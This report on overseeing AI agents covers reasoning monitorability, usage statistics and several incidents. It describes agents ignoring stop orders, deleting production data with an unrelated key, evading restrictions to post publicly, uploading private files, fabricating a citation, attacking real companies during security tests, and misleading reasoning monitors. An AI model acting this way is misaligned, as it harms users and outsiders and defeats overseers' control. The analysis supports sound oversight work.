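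### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it. The records agent might write, "Some of these customers have refund claims, but the instruction doesn't mention them, so I'll carry on." A reader could then stop the agent and correct the instruction before the first deletion. Reading the reasoning can help with validation while the agent is still working, which few other methods can do.

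The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so companies now commonly have a language model review the agents' actions, reasoning or both.

Such monitoring is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), oversight matters all the more because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

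An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If the agent writes that it has seen the refund claims and will delete them anyway, the manager has good reason to stop it. If it never mentions the claims, it may have overlooked them, or it may have considered them without writing that down. A clean transcript is weaker evidence the more a model can work out without writing, so the manager would be unwise to rely on one in place of a tool that blocks the deletion of open claims.

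## What use in the field and reported incidents show

A manager who can't run 300 trials or commission a proof still has to decide how closely to watch the agent. Usage records show how other people decide this, and incident reports show what happened when an agent went wrong. Most of this evidence comes from real work, where the person who answers the agent's questions also has other work to do.

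### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. Researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In the interface through which customers connect their own programs to Claude, they could see only single actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and not the larger tasks these belonged to. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

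Claude Code usually works alone only briefly. A turn lasts from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts, and the median turn took about 45 seconds. In autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work. At five deletions a second, the records agent would need 67 minutes, longer than almost all of these turns.

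Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a principal who relies on the result has good reason to want a higher success rate.

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

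This is plausible, but the two groups probably differ in more than experience. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have given up long before reaching 750 sessions. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more correction whoever set them.

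Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks got harder, its questions became more frequent than people's interruptions. The reasons for these stops and interruptions show how incomplete ordinary instructions are. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. When people interrupted, they were supplying missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time and changing the requirements 5% of the time. Anthropic warns that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

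In the customers' own programs, about 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is least practical. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but if these were spread evenly, a mission of 200 actions would include one or two.

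A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so supervising an agent has become a large part of some people's jobs.

None of these figures measure whether the work was right. If the records agent had run for 67 minutes with automatic approval and no interruptions, the run would be counted as an example of a user's trust, and the 400 lost refund claims would not appear in the statistics. Interruptions don't reliably indicate errors either, since 7% of them came from people who had already received enough help to carry on alone.

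The 2026 study on autonomy includes one measure of success. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged success from the sessions, so it would have missed any fault that neither the user nor the agent mentioned. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. A manager can't use that method to check whether an agent deleted the right records from a customer database.

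### Limits that the agent lost or ignored

Incident reports at least cover cases where someone knows that an agent's work went wrong. The most useful ones come from the people involved, who can say what they asked the agent to do.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her account and her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. An agent as fast as the records agent could have made 900 deletions in those three minutes.

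Yue blames the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Engineers call this compaction, and Yue says it lost her instruction to wait. According to Goldman (2026), she called the episode a "rookie mistake", because the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more runs on it would not have revealed the fault. The designers who saw their reward functions work only when food and water were close together had the same problem.

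Compaction doesn't explain everything. Yue's orders to stop were new, so the same compaction is unlikely to have removed them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She said she hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing the coding platform Replit when its agent ignored a declared freeze on changes, without any known compaction. The agent altered the live system and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

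An agent can also break a limit to follow another instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model built for very long tasks entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the message service the company uses, but the contest's instructions were to post on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. Earlier models had given up at that point.

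A person in the same position would probably have seen that an employer's order outranks a contest's rules. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model forgot the order or gave it less weight, but it found that its models were generally worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI quickly closed the post but couldn't undo the mistake, because other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cite it.

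In September 2026, OpenAI released six more reports from the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises them. In one, the instructions allowed agents to use only files on their own computers. When the agents found that they couldn't read one another's files, they uploaded the files to public websites. The limit was clear, and it was in the way of a result, as the restrictions on outside sites had been in the contest.

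In another of the six, a model had solved a problem by writing a program, but its instructions also required a citation from the web. It had no honest way to meet that requirement, and it uploaded a file so that it would have something to cite. This is specification gaming, because the citation was presumably required so that people could check the answer. An agent that reported "I calculated this myself, so there is no page to cite" would have served that purpose, even though it would not have followed the instruction.

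### A missing limit and a false assurance

Four of the most serious incidents happened in security tests of Anthropic's models. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them online, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic acknowledged in a September 2026 assessment that none of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

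Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. It attacked the same company in four separate runs. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The missing limit therefore explains much of this case, and one sentence in the prompt might have prevented it.

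An instruction about scope might have done less to restrain Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic reran the test with increasingly clear signs that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

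Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which first disclosed three of the incidents, treated them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were attacking a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. It now also blames the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and their recklessness, a readiness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

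The evidence for bias is inconclusive. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. But the copies hadn't seen the earlier context, which presumably included the assurance that there was no internet. Some of the difference may come from trust in the prompt, which a principal normally wants. The evidence for recklessness is stronger. A wrong guess would harm outsiders, so by the rule for when asking is worthwhile, even a modest chance that the systems were real was a reason to stop.

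A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, spent a long time testing whether its internet access was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It later corrected this conclusion and stopped attacking at once. That may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were also online by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. Removing the false assurance would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where it had been given internet access on purpose.

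### More access than the mission needed

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine job in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It did this with a key it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data.

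The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules, including one never to guess. This statement, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it after the outcome was known. Anthropic later had to revise an explanation that was based on a model's own words.

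One of the rules, which Crane attributes to Cursor, was also narrower than he suggests. As the agent quoted it, the rule banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and didn't mention databases. Whoever wrote it was probably thinking of accidents with code. Any engineer would infer that deleting a database is worse than deleting some code, but the agent drew that conclusion only after the event.

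Whatever the agent believed, it could not have deleted anything without the key. Crane's company had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also gave control over the stored data. He blames the hosting company, Railway, for offering no narrower keys. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a key to one project or environment, but he concedes that the process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because the restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a key works, not what it can do. A key for managing the live site's addresses might still have been able to delete that site's data.

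Most of these incidents involve more than one fault:

| Incident | Limit never stated | Limit lost or ignored | False belief | Broader access than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | No | Yes | Not known | Yes, the agent could delete when it only had to suggest |
| OpenAI's contest entry | No | Yes | Not known | Not intended, but the restrictions had a weakness |
| Opus 4.7's security test | Yes | No | Yes, about what was in scope | Yes, the internet |
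| Mythos 5's security test | Yes | No | Stated, but doubtful | Yes, the internet |
| PocketOS | Partly | Yes, the rule against guessing | Yes, about what the deletion would affect | Yes, the key |

Broad access appears in nearly every row, partly because an agent can do only the harm that its access permits. It is still the most practical fault to fix. If Yue had given her agent an account that could read email but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted her email even if compaction lost her instruction. This fix does not require knowing what the agent believed or remembered.

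This remedy doesn't work when the mission requires dangerous access. The records agent has to delete records, so the manager can't withhold that power. The company would need a tool that refuses to delete records with open claims, and someone would have to foresee the problem of open claims before building it.

### What people changed afterwards

After an incident, people usually revise the specification, the model or the agent's environment and try again, much as the designers of reward functions did, and they run the same risk of fixing only the failure they happened to see.

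Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made by a program, as it already did for deletions made through its website. Deletions by program previously took effect immediately. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. It also recovered PocketOS's data, which Crane had feared was lost when he wrote his account.

The delay would have spared PocketOS most of the damage, since the company noticed the loss within minutes. It would not have helped the manager of the records agent, who discovered the missing refund claims a week later. A delay works for failures that are obvious right away, but an omission in the instruction often takes longer to notice.

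Crane wants stronger protection, such as a confirmation step that the agent can't complete by itself. He argues that a model can fail to follow written rules, so the services it uses have to enforce them. The deletion supports his argument, but a person who approves many requests may approve a bad one.

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it. Reviewing the whole run matters because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. When OpenAI repeated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

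OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over several weeks. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number of runs, which the company doesn't give. After 300 runs with no serious case, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The repeated situations were also the ones that had prompted the changes, so they are a poor test of how the safeguards handle new kinds of failure.

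Anthropic added a test that simulates an exercise like those in its own incidents, misconfigured so that there is no solution among the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do harm on the real internet, though it may understate it if a model is merely good at finding reasons to call things simulated.

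The company also checked its monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated and no harm as real. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning to find out whether its instructions were wrong can be misled in the same way if the agent has given itself a convincing reason to carry on.

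Anthropic further tightened the isolation of its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. METR is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also says that a model should still behave properly when isolation fails, because no single protection always works.

### Why incidents don't reveal how common a fault is

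One incident proves that a fault can happen, but calculating how often it happens also requires a count of the missions in which it could have happened and didn't. Public reports almost never include that count. In another of OpenAI's six cases, a model in training wrote notes to itself to disregard its usual constraints. According to Forlini, this happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. Readers can't judge whether it was without knowing the number of training runs.

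Even when incidents are counted, the rate depends on which runs are included. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But most of the 141,000 runs presumably didn't have both a live connection and a tempting target. In a simulation of that situation, Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80% of the time. A principal therefore needs to know how often a mission will create such circumstances.

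The first search also missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Very few organisations could search on this scale, and most organisations that use agents may not keep detailed enough records to try. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which records developers should keep and what incident reports should include, so that investigators can work out the causes.

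Public knowledge of incidents also depends on who chooses to report them. According to Fortune (2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, though the EU's AI Act may require reports of serious cases. Outsiders revealed the episode before OpenAI did. Employees also miss some incidents within their own companies. AiNews reports that an automatic monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents found every incident that employees had reported, along with others they had missed.

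Collecting many incidents doesn't remove these biases. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. That share can't be applied to misbehaving agents in general, because the compilers picked the most interesting cases from their own tests and took most of the rest from companies' published reports. Anthropic's reports alone supplied 21 of the 44, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. A company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. The compilers can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

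The catalogue also leaves out honest misunderstandings, such as the one that lost the refund claims, because it covers only agents that acted deliberately. That case would be unlikely to make the news either, since a manager finding 400 gaps in a database is less newsworthy than a founder losing everything in nine seconds. Public incidents therefore probably overrepresent sudden, visible harm and underrepresent the slow harm that incomplete instructions tend to cause.

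Surveys ask many companies whether their agents have ever "gone rogue". The share that answers yes is a poor measure of how reliable the agents are, because a company that runs more missions has more chances for one to fail.

Suppose each mission has an independent one in 10,000 chance of going wrong. About 10% of companies that run 1,000 missions would have had at least one failure, compared with about 63% of those that run 10,000. The second group would look far worse in a survey, although its agents are just as reliable. The share of companies that have had a failure would also rise every year as companies gave agents more work, even if the agents were improving.

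The answers also depend on how respondents interpret "rogue". One may count any unexpected action, while another may count only a disaster. Some will blame the agent for following a bad instruction. Others will answer "no" because nobody has checked, so a company with good monitoring can appear to have worse agents than one with no monitoring. A survey sponsor that sells tools for controlling agents also has an interest in a frightening result.

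A more informative survey would ask each company to pick 100 finished missions at random and have someone who knows the business compare the results with what the principal wanted. This would take far longer than ticking a box, but it would show how often agents fail and could uncover failures like the lost refund claims, which nobody had thought to report.
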